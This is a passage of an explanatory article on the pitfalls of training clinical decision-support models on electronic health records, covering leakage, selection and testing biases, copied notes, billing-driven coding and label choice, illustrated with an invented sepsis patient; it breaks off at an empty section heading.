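# Medical Records as Training Data: The Gap Between Data Collected for Care and Data Used to Build Decision Support

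## What medical records are for and what a training set requires

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record of measurements, orders, notes, codes and bills that clinicians and administrators keep on a patient. Hospitals and clinics use these records to treat people, to hand them over from one shift or department to the next, and to get paid. Developers reuse the same records, often many thousands at a time, to build clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice, warnings or risk scores. This is a secondary use, meaning any use of care records for a purpose other than caring for the patient they describe. *Guideline for secondary use of health records* also lists research, quality improvement and policy planning as secondary uses, and the European Union now has a regulation on secondary use.

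Electronic health records (EHRs) that could serve as training data are plentiful. In the United States, federal incentives helped push EHR adoption above 80% of hospitals and close to 90% of office practices, according to *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research*. Research on EHRs has also grown. A PubMed search for "electronic health record" returns fewer than 6,000 studies from 2014 and over 10,000 from 2024, according to *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions*.

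### What the record holds and whom it serves

Nurses and doctors type most of the record into what *Unlocking the Potential of Electronic Health Records for Health Research* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2020) calls the front end. Behind it is the back end, a warehouse of linked tables. The data are recorded at very different intervals. *Practical guidance on artificial intelligence for health-care data* (Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues, 2019) lists monitor signals sampled every thousandth of a second, vital signs that staff note hourly, laboratory tests ordered as needed, and notes that clinicians write when a patient's care passes to other staff.

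Ruth Keller, an invented patient, is 68 and two days out from bowel surgery. At 21:40 a nurse measures a temperature of 38.4 °C and a pulse of 112, and enters both at 22:15, after finishing the round. The nurse phones the doctor on call, but nobody records the call. At 23:10 the doctor examines Keller, orders a blood culture (a test that grows bacteria from a blood sample) and a lactate measurement (high lactate can mean that tissues are short of oxygen), and prescribes an antibiotic, which the nurse gives at 23:50. The lactate result arrives at 00:20. At 01:30 the doctor finishes a note that mentions possible sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Two days later the laboratory reports bacteria in the culture. Eleven days later, when Keller is already home, a hospital coder reads the chart and assigns a sepsis code for the bill.

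Each of those entries had an intended reader. The temperature was for the next nurse, the culture order for the laboratory, the doctor's note for the morning team, and the coder's work for whoever pays for the stay. Hospitals also use the record to compute quality-of-care figures and to get an insurer's approval, two of the purposes that *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies* lists. In the interviews behind *Enhancing Standardized and Structured Recording by Elderly Care Physicians*, Dutch doctors often said that they record things to have a justification ready if something goes wrong or somebody complains. One admitted to writing down a lot "just in case". Research was a lower priority for them. *Electronic health records to facilitate clinical research* points out that some record systems began as billing software and were not designed around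 clinical work.

Developers of algorithms are not among these readers. Staff almost never document care with an algorithm in mind, as Ghassemi and colleagues observe.

### What a model needs

Some decision support uses rules that people write, such as an alert when a patient's temperature is above 38 °C and pulse is above 90. Machine-learning decision support instead uses a model, a formula with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes until the outputs fit past cases. Those cases, prepared as examples, form the training set. Each example has inputs (the facts that go into the formula) and a label (the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict).

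Keller's stay might become one row in a table: age 68, two days since surgery, temperature 38.4, pulse 112, lactate blank, label "sepsis". That row has to meet requirements that the chart did not. All rows need the same columns, so somebody must decide how to handle the blank lactate value. Every row also needs a label, even if nobody examined the patient for sepsis. Somebody must also define the cohort, meaning the patients or hospital stays that remain after inclusion and exclusion rules are applied. Those rules must settle, for example, whether to include children or people who already had sepsis when they arrived.

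A training set also needs a prediction time, the moment at which the model must give its answer using only the information available by then. If Keller's prediction time is 23:00, the temperature and pulse are already on the screen, but the nurse's phone call is not recorded anywhere. The culture order, the antibiotic, the lactate result and the sepsis code all come after 23:00, although a developer who opens the chart a year later will find them beside the temperature. Using any of them as an input would be leakage, which is the use, in training or testing, of information that would not be available at prediction time.

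Developers judge a finished model on examples it did not learn from. Suppose it scores 1,000 surgical patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis within a day, and raises an alert whenever the score passes a chosen threshold.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

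Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, determines how often nurses respond to false alarms. Here, seven alerts in ten send somebody to a patient who is not developing sepsis, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity look respectable. PPV also depends on how common sepsis is in the cohort. On a ward where 10 patients in 1,000 develop it, the same sensitivity and specificity give 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, a PPV of about 7%.

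Developers often lead with a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on any threshold. It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 1,000 patients make 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.85 means that the model scores the patient with the outcome higher in 40,375 of them. Because every pair contains one patient with the outcome and one without, the AUROC does not reflect how rare the outcome is, and a model with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms.

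All of these figures are accurate only if the label is correct. If the coder had missed Keller's sepsis, a correct alert would have appeared in the table as a false one.

### Two paths from the bedside

Albu, Gao and colleagues built a model at the University Hospitals Leuven, in Belgium, to predict bloodstream infections associated with central lines (catheters in large veins). Their paper, *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025), divides the process of getting from bedside care to a model into three stages and lists more than 40 problems that developers can run into.

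Data reaches a training set in three stages. In collection, staff type entries and devices record measurements. In extraction, an engineer employed by the hospital or the EHR vendor copies data from the working databases into simpler tables, such as one for drugs and one for measurements. In preparation, a researcher turns those tables into a training set by applying the cohort rules, attaching labels, computing inputs and cleaning the data. At every stage, the data can become a less complete or less accurate description of the patient. The nurse didn't type everything they knew about Keller. An extraction query can join the wrong tables. Preparation code can also have bugs, and more complex code is likely to have more of them.

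When the model is live, extraction and preparation run again for one patient at a time. A new laboratory result or a timer triggers a request. Code extracts that patient's data, and a prediction service prepares the data, runs the model and sends a score back to the EHR, which displays it as an alert or a flag in the chart. Albu and colleagues describe the live system as reproducing extraction and preparation identically.

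Live data must be extracted and prepared identically to the training data because a trained model is a fixed formula. It learned from records prepared in one way, and it has no check for whether live records were prepared slightly differently. Suppose the developer filled in blank lactates with the ward average, but the live service fills them in with zero. At 23:00 nobody has measured Keller's lactate, so the model receives a value that no living patient has and returns a meaningless score. No error message appears, and the developer's test results remain just as good because the test patients' data went through the developer's own pipeline.

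Using the same code in development and in the live system does not close the gap either. The developer extracted the record, *r*, months after discharge, when it held late notes, corrected values and final codes. The live system uses *r* as it stands at 23:00, so the record differs even though *e* and *p* are the same.

*Implications of Data Extraction and Processing of Electronic Health Records* (Van Essen, Twickler et al., 2025) compared two Dutch research databases that draw on the same eight general practices. The study matched 41,857 patients across the two. One database held an average of 1.61 illness episodes per patient for 2019, and the other held 3.74. The difference probably arose because one database took episodes as the doctor had recorded them, while the other constructed them with its own algorithm. Ordinary consultations, which both databases defined the same way, were nearly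 equal, at 4.33 and 4.30. No model was running on these databases, but one trained on an "episodes" column from the first and then given live data from the second would treat the average patient as having more than twice as much illness.

Albu and colleagues recommend sometimes leaving a flaw in the historical data uncorrected. If the live system cannot make the same correction, fixing the flaw can make the data more accurate but the model worse.

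### Where the worry comes from

The suspicion that care records are poorly suited to other uses is older than electronic records. Its classic statement is a chapter that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel wrote with Egon Bittner for the 1967 book *Studies in Ethnomethodology*. The German version is Garfinkel (2000), *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* ("good" organisational reasons for "bad" clinic records).

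Garfinkel's team wanted to know what criteria a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, used to choose applicants for treatment. They expected to find the answer in the clinic's folders and went through 661 cases. The coders could identify the clinician who took part in the intake interview in 99.7% of cases, but the patient's occupation in only 39% and the patient's motivation for therapy, which would seem relevant to the choice, in only 28%. The team had to abandon many other items, even after hiring trained sociologists as coders and allowing them to draw inferences.

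Garfinkel thought carelessness was the least interesting explanation for "bad" clinic records, because they were bad in much the same ways from clinic to clinic and stayed bad despite attempts at reform. Part of the reason was staff time, since age and sex can be recorded at a glance but a work history takes an interview. Staff also could not know which facts future researchers would want. But he put most weight on the folder's purpose. A ledger of instalment payments is what he called an actuarial record. It follows fixed rules, and anyone who knows them can read off the balance. Clinic staff, he argued, assemble a folder more like the papers behind a contract. It holds fragments that a competent insider could use to show, if asked, that clinic and patient had dealt with each other properly. The insider can do this because he or she knows the people, the routines and what went without saying.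 A researcher who tries to read the folder as a ledger will keep finding that data are missing.

One of his observations is especially relevant to model developers. When a clinic changes its policy, staff or procedures, the terms on a form can change meaning even if the wording stays the same. He also addressed the obvious reply that clinics keep records for patients, not for research, and agreed with it entirely because it was the point he had been making.

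In a two-page editorial, *Use and Abuse of Computer-Stored Medical Records*, van der Lei (1991) proposed what he called the first law of medical informatics: "Data shall be used only for the purpose for which they were collected." Peek and Rodrigues (2018), in *Three controversies in health data science*, explain his reason, which was that people easily misread health data outside the context in which it was collected. Billing codes are a standard example. *Graph-based signal integration for high-throughput phenotyping* points out that a provider bills only for the conditions it treats, so one hospital's codes can leave out an illness that another hospital is managing. Van der Lei's law is a norm, and taken literally it would forbid machine-learning decision support built on care records, as well as a good deal of epidemiology.

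A more workable version came from the same university, Erasmus in Rotterdam, eight years later. In *The contextual nature of medical information*, Berg and Goorman (1999) agreed that medical information is entangled with the circumstances of its production, but held that people can disentangle it, with more work needed the more varied the settings in which it has to be usable. They also asked who does this work and who benefits. Keller's nurse could log the phone call with a time and a reason, which would take the nurse a minute and help a developer whom the nurse will never meet. We can then examine the worry for any particular model by asking whether anybody has done this work.

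### The case for reuse

Following van der Lei's rule would leave gaps in the evidence about many patients. The main alternative source of medical evidence is the randomised trial, in which researchers select the patients, assign treatments by chance and specify every measurement, and trials exclude many of the people doctors treat. He, Morales and Guthrie (2020), in *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions*, reviewed the evidence on exclusions and found that half of 305 trials excluded more than three-quarters of the people with the condition. *A Digital Tool for Clinical Evidence–Driven Guideline Development* cites this result as a reason to look beyond trials. In Alberta, 38% of more than 125,000 cancer patients would have failed common entry criteria, many simply for being over 75, according to an analysis described in *Rationale, Strengths,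 and Limitations of Real-World Evidence in Oncology*.

This argument is stronger for decision support than for most research, because a model that will advise on a hospital's ordinary patients ought to learn from ordinary patients, and the hospital already has their records.

Records are also cheap, plentiful, and cover many years. Peek and Rodrigues give the example of a study that linked the records of 10.9 million Australians to ask whether CT scans cause cancer. Earlier research had relied largely on data from atomic bomb survivors. Cancer was 24% more common among people who had had a scan, but some of them may have been scanned because of symptoms from a cancer that had not yet been diagnosed. The researchers excluded anyone diagnosed with cancer in the year after the scan, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Another ten million records would not help, because a larger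 sample reduces random error but not bias. This bias is less of a problem for a prediction model than for a study of causes, since the model only needs the association to hold. But the association will hold only as long as doctors keep ordering scans for the same reasons as the doctors in the old records.

The records are often accurate. Van Essen and colleagues cite studies that judged them reliable enough to identify symptoms and diseases without further checks, and in their own comparison the two Dutch databases gave almost the same figure for diabetes, 64.2 and 64.7 patients per 1,000 patient-years. *Identification of mental health and quality of life outcomes* reports that general practitioners in the United Kingdom mostly confirmed the recorded diagnoses they reviewed, so the codes had a high positive predictive value (PPV). The review urges caution about this result. Few researchers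 had checked sensitivity, or how many ill patients the codes miss, and a doctor who verifies a code by rereading the record it came from will usually agree with it.

Even a record without errors may not be enough to train a model for use at the bedside. A researcher counting people with diabetes needs the diabetes codes to be correct. A sepsis model needs to learn from facts in the order they became visible. Keller's sepsis code was correct, but it came eleven days too late to be useful at 23:00. It would also help to know why someone looked for each fact, but *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* warns that records document what happened and when without spelling out why.

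Direct evidence on decision support is more limited than the volume of EHR research suggests. *Secondary use of health records for prediction, detection, and treatment planning* (Pant, Nytrø and colleagues, 2025) searched five databases and included 13 studies. The number is low partly because the search required a phrase such as "secondary use", which many people who build these models would not use. Still, most of the 13 studies were retrospective, and none focused on systems that work well on completely unseen data.

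## How care decides what is measured, written and coded

A fact reaches the record only after several people have made decisions. A patient feels ill enough to see a doctor, the doctor decides to order a test, a nurse draws the blood, and after discharge a coder codes the stay for billing. Statisticians call this chain the data-generating process. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, follow Hripcsak and Albers in treating the record as an indirect measure of a patient's health. For example, the date on a diabetes code is the day a doctor made the diagnosis, but the disease may have begun years earlier.

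A model trained on such records learns about both illness and a hospital's practices. Those practices often help it predict, but they can change from year to year and differ between hospitals.

### Who gets into the record

People who do not seek care leave no data. *From Data-Driven to Purpose-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (Anadria, Dobbe and colleagues, 2025) describes the decision to seek care as a filter on who appears in a dataset. Men seek less care than women in some societies, and wealthier people tend to be overrepresented in patient datasets.

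These absences are harder to spot than an empty cell in a table, because the missing person has no row. *Moving beyond the empty cell* (El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) calls this "invisible missing data". In one of its examples, cardiac arrest outside hospital in the United States, Black patients are less likely to be resuscitated by a bystander, wait longer for an ambulance and are less likely to reach a hospital, so hospital data on survival leave many of them out. Those who do arrive are less likely to get urgent heart procedures, partly because hospitals differ in what they can offer at night. A model could then link a death rate to race when it was due to the hospital's facilities, and El Mir and colleagues fear that this would lead doctors to stop treatment too early.

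Patients can also drop out of the record partway. Indigenous Australians are almost four times as likely as other Australians to discharge themselves from intensive care against medical advice. People who leave this way had about 46% higher mortality over eight years, with a wide confidence interval of 1% to 110%. Their illness continues after their data stop, so a model trained on the incomplete data will underestimate how sick such patients are.

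The usual tests do not always show a model performing worse for groups with less access to care. Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024), in *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, trained four kinds of model to recognise childhood obesity in 9,554 children from the Philadelphia area. The models did somewhat better for African American children and for children on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Campbell and colleagues suggest that this was because the most predictive diagnoses were more common in those children. But every child in the study had made at least two visits at which staff measured height and weight, so children who rarely see a doctor were in neither the training data nor the test data. To find out how many people are missing, a developer has to compare the cohort with a count from outside the hospital, such as a census of the district it serves.

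### Which tests staff order, and when

Sicker patients get more tests. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia by the physical-status class that anaesthetists assign before an operation. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients in class 1.

The time of a test is also informative. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, hospitals draw routine blood samples early in the morning so that results are ready for the team's round three or four hours later. A sample taken at another time often means that someone is worried about the patient.

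Agniel and colleagues measured how informative this timing is, and their study is still the standard reference. It covered 669,452 people treated at two Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005. For each of 272 laboratory tests, the researchers picked one result per patient at random. They then compared how well two sets of predictors, each added to age, sex and race, predicted whether the patient would be alive three years after the study year ended. The first set was the result itself, with any "high" or "low" flag. The second was the test's timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and, if the patient had had the same test before, the time since then.

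Having had a test predicted survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors tend to order at check-ups. In the models that used two consecutive tests, timing or result improved the prediction for 174 kinds of test, and timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of them (68%).

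The white blood cell count, which rises in many infections, shows how large the effect can be. The table compares a normal count taken at a time that suggests concern with abnormal counts taken at routine times.

| Normal count | Three-year survival | Abnormal count | Three-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 4 am | 85.4% | At 4 pm | 93.0% (low), 91.4% (high) |
| On a Sunday | 87.8% | On a Wednesday | 87.4% (low), 88.8% (high) |
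| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% (low), 95.3% (high) |

Most patients whom doctors see at four in the morning are already ill, so a blood test at that hour can be linked to death without causing it. Doctors also repeat a blood count within a day when something concerns them. Many night-time samples come from inpatients, but separating inpatients from other patients explained only part of the difference in deaths.

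The study's outcome data came mostly from a federal death file that the hospitals match to their patients, so the finding is less likely to simply reflect closer follow-up of patients who had many tests. The main limitation is that Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, with one kind of test at a time. They did not show that timing still predicts better than results once a model includes dozens of results, diagnoses and drugs. Even in their data, timing's advantage depends on having two tests to compare. With only one test, the result was the best single predictor for 106 of the 248 kinds of test, and the hour of the day was best for 104.

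In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a much richer model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models), on 2.8 million laboratory results from 3,905 patients in Munich. The patients had either multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, or ovarian cancer. The model predicts which of 162 complications will newly appear in a patient's codes within about two years. It reached an average AUROC of 0.734, where guessing gives 0.5. A simpler version that received only the number of tests and the time they spanned reached 0.649, which is more than half of the full model's improvement over guessing.

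The full model, however, depended mainly on which test each value came from, rather than on how many tests were done. When the team shuffled which test's values went into which input, leaving the overall amount of testing unchanged, the model's AUROC fell to 0.57. The team had also deliberately made test counts less useful to the model by including only 39 routine tests, averaging repeats from the same day and filling in missing results with estimates. They point out that laboratories run many of these tests as a fixed panel, so a sodium value usually means only that a doctor ordered the panel, not that anybody suspected a sodium problem. A model built with fewer precautions could rely much more on testing patterns.

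How often patients are tested also depends on things other than illness. El Mir and colleagues describe an analysis of almost 25,000 patients in MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of American hospital records. Staff in intensive care measured blood sugar 6% more often in Black patients and 11% more often in Hispanic patients than in white patients who were equally ill by the available measures. They measured it 8% more often in patients who spoke English than in those who did not. One possible reason is that waking a patient at night takes more work when the nurse has to find an interpreter first. A model that associates frequent testing with severe illness could underestimate the risk of a patient who does not speak English.

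Researchers can also misread these patterns. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rise and fall in critically ill patients' glucose that researchers first attributed to the body clock. A later analysis found that at least part of this pattern came from more frequent sampling of sicker patients. Weighting each value by the time it covered reduced the effect considerably.

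### Several reasons for the same test

Doctors order the same test for different reasons, and the results end up in the same table. Anadria and colleagues give the example of electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity, from a hospital neurology department. Some patients had an EEG to check for epilepsy after a first event that looked like a seizure. Others had one during an investigation for dementia or delirium. The dementia patients are likely to be older, and the specialist who read their recordings was answering a different question.

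To see how this can affect a test result, suppose a dataset holds 600 recordings from a seizure clinic, 180 of them with signs of epilepsy, and 400 from a memory clinic, 8 of them with such signs. Without using the brain waves, a model could give every seizure-clinic patient a high score and every memory-clinic patient a low one, and its AUROC would be 0.72. It might be able to identify the clinic from the patient's age alone. But within the seizure clinic, where a doctor would want to use the model, every patient gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

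Something similar happened in the Munich study. Lübberstedt and colleagues report that the model's AUROC for cancer that had spread to other organs was 0.73 among all patients, but only 0.61 among those with myeloma and 0.64 among those with ovarian cancer. Codes for spread to the lungs or digestive organs were far more common in ovarian cancer than in myeloma (27.5% against 1.2%), so telling the two cancers apart was already useful for predicting spread.

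Splitting the results by clinical pathway requires knowing each patient's pathway, which the record often omits. *International Changes in COVID-19 Clinical Trajectories Across 315 Hospitals and 6 Countries* could not separate patients admitted because of COVID-19 from those admitted for something else who also tested positive. Anadria and colleagues note that data scientists often learn that a dataset mixes such groups only by working closely with clinicians who know the department.

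### What staff write, and what they copy

Staff choose which findings to write down, and colleagues in the same department use different words for the same condition. Some entries also reflect unstated judgements. Anadria and colleagues mention data in which patients whose families visited were more likely to die. If nurses encourage visits when a patient looks seriously ill, a recorded visit reflects the nurse's judgement of the patient's condition, and preventing visits would not reduce deaths.

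Much of the text in clinical notes repeats earlier text from the same patient's record. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) searched 104 million notes from Penn Medicine, a health system in Pennsylvania, for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. These runs contained 50.1% of all the words. A little over half of the repeated text came from the note's author, and the rest came from other people. The method misses paraphrases, but it also counts shared templates as repetition.

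The share of repeated text rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. That increase may be partly an artefact, because the collection begins in January 2015 and notes from the first year had few earlier notes to match. The hospitals also switched to a different inpatient record system after 2017. The overall level is in line with older work. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* cites a small study that found 54% redundancy within patients' progress notes.

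Steinkamp and colleagues attribute the copying to the software rather than to careless doctors. The software requires a separate note for every visit and every author, and copying is the main way to keep facts visible while they are still true.

However, copied text can stay in a patient's notes after it is no longer true. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, studied 60,127 notes from an intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon, where the record system logs whether each character was typed, pasted or inserted by a template. In notes by residents (doctors in specialist training), the pasted share rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. A reviewer then compared the pasted text in 173 notes with medication records, orders and X-ray reports, and found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes.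 One note included a statement, copied from two days before, that there was no new imaging, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past day.

The reviewer did not check typed text for comparison, so this figure may include errors that pasting did not cause. Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving, and a doctor can make the same mistake when typing a new plan. Of the three types of error, only out-of-date statements (11% of the total) became more common as the pasted share of a note increased. Both studies ended before AI tools that draft notes came into wide use.

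Developers can't assume that each mention of a diagnosis is a separate judgement, because clinicians may copy text from earlier notes. At 01:30 the doctor wrote that Ruth Keller, the invented surgical patient, possibly had sepsis. If colleagues paste that sentence into the next four daily notes, a program will count five mentions, although only one doctor made the judgement. The sentence might still be there on day four even if the laboratory had found no bacteria and the team had stopped suspecting sepsis.

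### Codes and payment

Coders work from the discharge summary of a hospital stay and pick codes from a standard list, usually a version of the International Classification of Diseases. Under many payment systems, the main diagnosis largely determines what the hospital receives. *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System* (Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues, 2026) audited 445 stays from 2023 at a Malaysian teaching hospital. Experts coded each main diagnosis again without seeing the original code, and their code matched the original in 76.4% of cases. The original code was right in 81% of cases when the discharge summary stated the diagnosis in full, but in only about 40% when the diagnosis was blank, vague or abbreviated. An earlier review cited in the paper found a median accuracy of 83.2%, with studies ranging from 50.5% to 97.8%.

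These audits test how accurately coders translate the written record into codes, not whether the diagnosis was right. The Malaysian experts worked from the same discharge summaries as the coders, so if a doctor had written down the wrong disease, both would have coded it and their agreement would have counted as a correct code. A model that uses the code as its label is therefore trained on the doctor's mistakes as well as the coder's.

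In emergency departments, clinicians usually choose the code themselves while the patient is still there. In *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, Tran, Tham and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers judge the codes of 300 visits to Tasmania's four public emergency departments. The reviewers agreed on 208 visits. Of the codes for those visits, 66.8% were correct, 15.9% were acceptable but too general to be of much use for research, and 4.3% were clearly wrong. Leaving out the other 92 visits probably makes the codes look better than they are, since those are likely to be the unclear cases.

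Payment can push codes in a particular direction, which is worse for a model than random error. The most direct form is upcoding, choosing a more serious or better-paid code than the chart supports. Azzeri and colleagues sorted codes only into accurate and inaccurate, so their audit cannot separate upcoding from honest mistakes. Payment can also distort codes without any dishonesty. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* notes that a sleep clinic needs a sleep apnoea code to get paid for testing a patient for it, so the code does not always mean that the patient has sleep apnoea. Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses.

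*Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives an example from sepsis. Doctors can give a patient with dangerously low blood pressure albumin, a protein solution, or a cheaper salt solution. Because albumin costs more, a patient who gets it is more likely to receive a sepsis code. Among patients given the salt solution, only the most severe cases get the code. Among patients with the code, those given albumin will therefore have better outcomes, even if albumin did nothing for them. A prediction model trained on the same codes would learn to recognise sepsis that was expensive to treat.

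Coding rules also differ between countries. When Lübberstedt and colleagues ran their Munich model on MIMIC-IV, an American dataset, its AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.56 for fungal infections and from 0.66 to 0.56 for bacterial infections, but only from 0.74 to 0.69 for kidney disease. The team gives as possible reasons different rules on whether coders must name the germ and different payments for secondary diagnoses. They could not separate these effects from real differences between the patients, who in MIMIC-IV were in hospital with acute illness.

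### Changes over the years and gaps between institutions

Instruments introduce their own errors into the data. El Mir and colleagues report that a pulse oximeter, the clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, can give falsely high readings in people with dark skin. Checks for unusual values will not find this error because a false reading of 96% looks the same as a true one.

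Laboratories replace their equipment and hospitals redesign their forms. *Variation in methods, results and reporting in electronic health record-based studies*, a review of research on gout, also lists changes in diagnostic codes, diagnostic guidelines and payment practices. Any of these changes can produce a rise in a diagnosis over ten years. The Munich records span 26 years of such changes, but the model's performance did not steadily decline: the average AUROC was 0.72 before 2013, 0.66 from 2013 to 2018 and 0.75 after that. However, the team assigned patients to the training and test sets at random, so the model had already learned from patients of every period. The results therefore give only limited reassurance about a model in use, which has to work on patients from years after its training data ends.

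Many patients also get care in more than one place. In another example from Anadria and colleagues, the specialist who interprets an EEG sends a letter to the patient's neurologist, who may work at a different institution. The neurologist decides on a diagnosis and treatment, which the specialist may never hear about. If the specialist found no sign of epilepsy and the patient later had a seizure, the hospital that made the recording may still have the case recorded as a correct negative. A model trained on that hospital's data can learn to match the specialist's readings but cannot learn which ones were wrong. El Mir and colleagues add that marginalised groups in the United States more often have their care split between institutions, so their records have more of these gaps.

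Lübberstedt and colleagues measured part of this problem. In 34.3% of their test examples, the patient was alive but had less than the full two years of follow-up on file, so the label "no complication" might be wrong. Leaving out complication-free examples with incomplete follow-up raised the AUROC only slightly, from 0.751 to 0.764. This check accounts for patients who stopped coming to the Munich hospital, but not for those who kept coming for cancer treatment and had a heart attack treated at another hospital.

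### Tracing a single entry

A developer can examine these mechanisms by asking, for each field, who enters it, when, what prompts the entry and who would notice a mistake. The table gives the answers for three entries from Keller's stay.

| | Pulse of 112 | Lactate result | Sepsis code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters it | The ward nurse, by hand | The laboratory's system | A hospital coder |
| When | Measured at 21:40, entered at 22:15 | Ordered at 23:10, reported at 00:20 | After discharge |
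| Prompted by | The evening round | The doctor's suspicion of sepsis | The bill |
| Who would notice an error | The next person to take her pulse, if the number is far off | The laboratory, or the doctor waiting for the result | An auditor or the payer, if the code affects payment |

The pulse is the closest of the three to a neutral measurement, because the nurse takes everybody's on the round. It is still subject to the 35-minute delay and to typing errors, and nobody would have questioned 102 if the nurse had typed it. A pulse taken at 22:50 because Keller looked unwell would go in the same column but mean something different, and the developer would have to ask the ward how to tell the two apart.

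The lactate number is probably accurate, since a machine produced it and a doctor was waiting for it. But it exists only because the doctor already suspected sepsis. Most patients on the same ward who have no lactate result didn't seem to need the test, but a few should have had it. The developer therefore needs to know when the ward orders the test. If surgeons there start ordering lactate for everyone after bowel surgery, a result will no longer indicate that a doctor suspected sepsis, even though the data column will look the same.

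The coder never met Keller, so the sepsis code depends on the two entries before it, the doctor's note and the discharge summary. Some systems do not record who assigned a code. One is used in Tasmania's emergency departments, where any clinician can assign a code to any patient, including one they have not treated.

Hospitals look for coding errors mainly where the codes affect payment. *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System* describes a Korean hospital that screens three groups of codes every day: codes for diagnoses that are often refused payment, codes from unusually costly stays, and codes that state whether a condition was present on admission. The system flagged 576 of 17,138 items, and coders confirmed 50 of those as errors. If Keller's coder had left out sepsis and the omission had fallen outside those groups, the hospital would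 have had little reason to look for it.

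## Stating the decision and choosing the outcome to predict

"Help with sepsis" is too vague to train a model on. On Ruth Keller's ward, the decision might be whether the doctor on call should examine her at 23:00 or leave her for the morning round. This wording specifies who acts, when, and on which patients. To make that decision, the doctor would like to know who will get worse from an infection in the next few hours if nobody treats it, so that is the outcome to predict. No column in the record holds it, so the developer has to choose a substitute that is recorded, and this becomes the label.

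Researchers call the thing one wants to know the construct, and a label has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct. A sepsis code, a high lactate and a prescription for antibiotics each capture part of Keller's situation, so a model trained on each would predict something different. A high AUROC doesn't show that the label was a good choice, because AUROC measures only how well a model predicts that label.

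### Starting from the decision or from the data

Developers can also start from the data, by looking at which outcomes they contain and choosing the ones a model predicts well. *Glyph* (2026) takes this approach in a tool for making scientific discoveries from clinical data. The tool's developers grouped 16,553 diagnosis codes into 1,692 conditions and found 1,278 with enough cases. They ranked these by how well their models could predict them from a CT scan and other data, and kept the top 150. A manual review then removed nine that were not really diseases, such as "other abnormal blood chemistry". This is a sensible way to look for unexpected signals, but it is risky for decision support because an outcome can be easy to predict even if no clinician needs the prediction.

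In *Burying the Lead* (2025), Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues studied what happens when a team has a clinical goal but lets the available data determine the label. They searched for papers published from January 2023 to June 2024 on decision support that uses the free text of electronic health records, and ten met their criteria. For each paper, they worked out what the tool would have to predict to serve its stated goal, and who or what would have to supply the labels. In three of the ten, the developers' label did not match what the goal required.

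One team wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the hospital's official urgency criteria. Too few past referrals followed those criteria, and relabelling the rest by hand would have taken too long, so the team trained its model on the categories that staff had assigned in the past, mistakes included. Another team wanted to catch depression that cancer doctors overlook, but depression that nobody notices doesn't appear in the record. The team tried several substitutes for the missing diagnoses, and none was good enough. A third team wanted to match people with low back pain to the treatment that would help them most, but its data showed only where doctors had referred patients, not whether the patients got better.

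All three teams discussed the problem in their papers. They carried on because the data could still serve some other purpose, such as faster triage or a test of whether adding text improves accuracy. Kernahan and colleagues accept that this can be useful science, but object that the summaries left out the caveat. The back-pain paper's abstract includes the phrase "suggesting optimal treatments", although nobody had measured which treatments were optimal. Kernahan and colleagues also warn that speeding up a flawed process can make it harder to improve later. They recommend that developers start from the goal and work out what data they need, and agree in advance on what result would end the project.

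Ten papers on one kind of tool can't show how common the problem is. The other seven may also have the problem, because Kernahan and colleagues could judge the labels only from what the papers reported.

### Where labels come from

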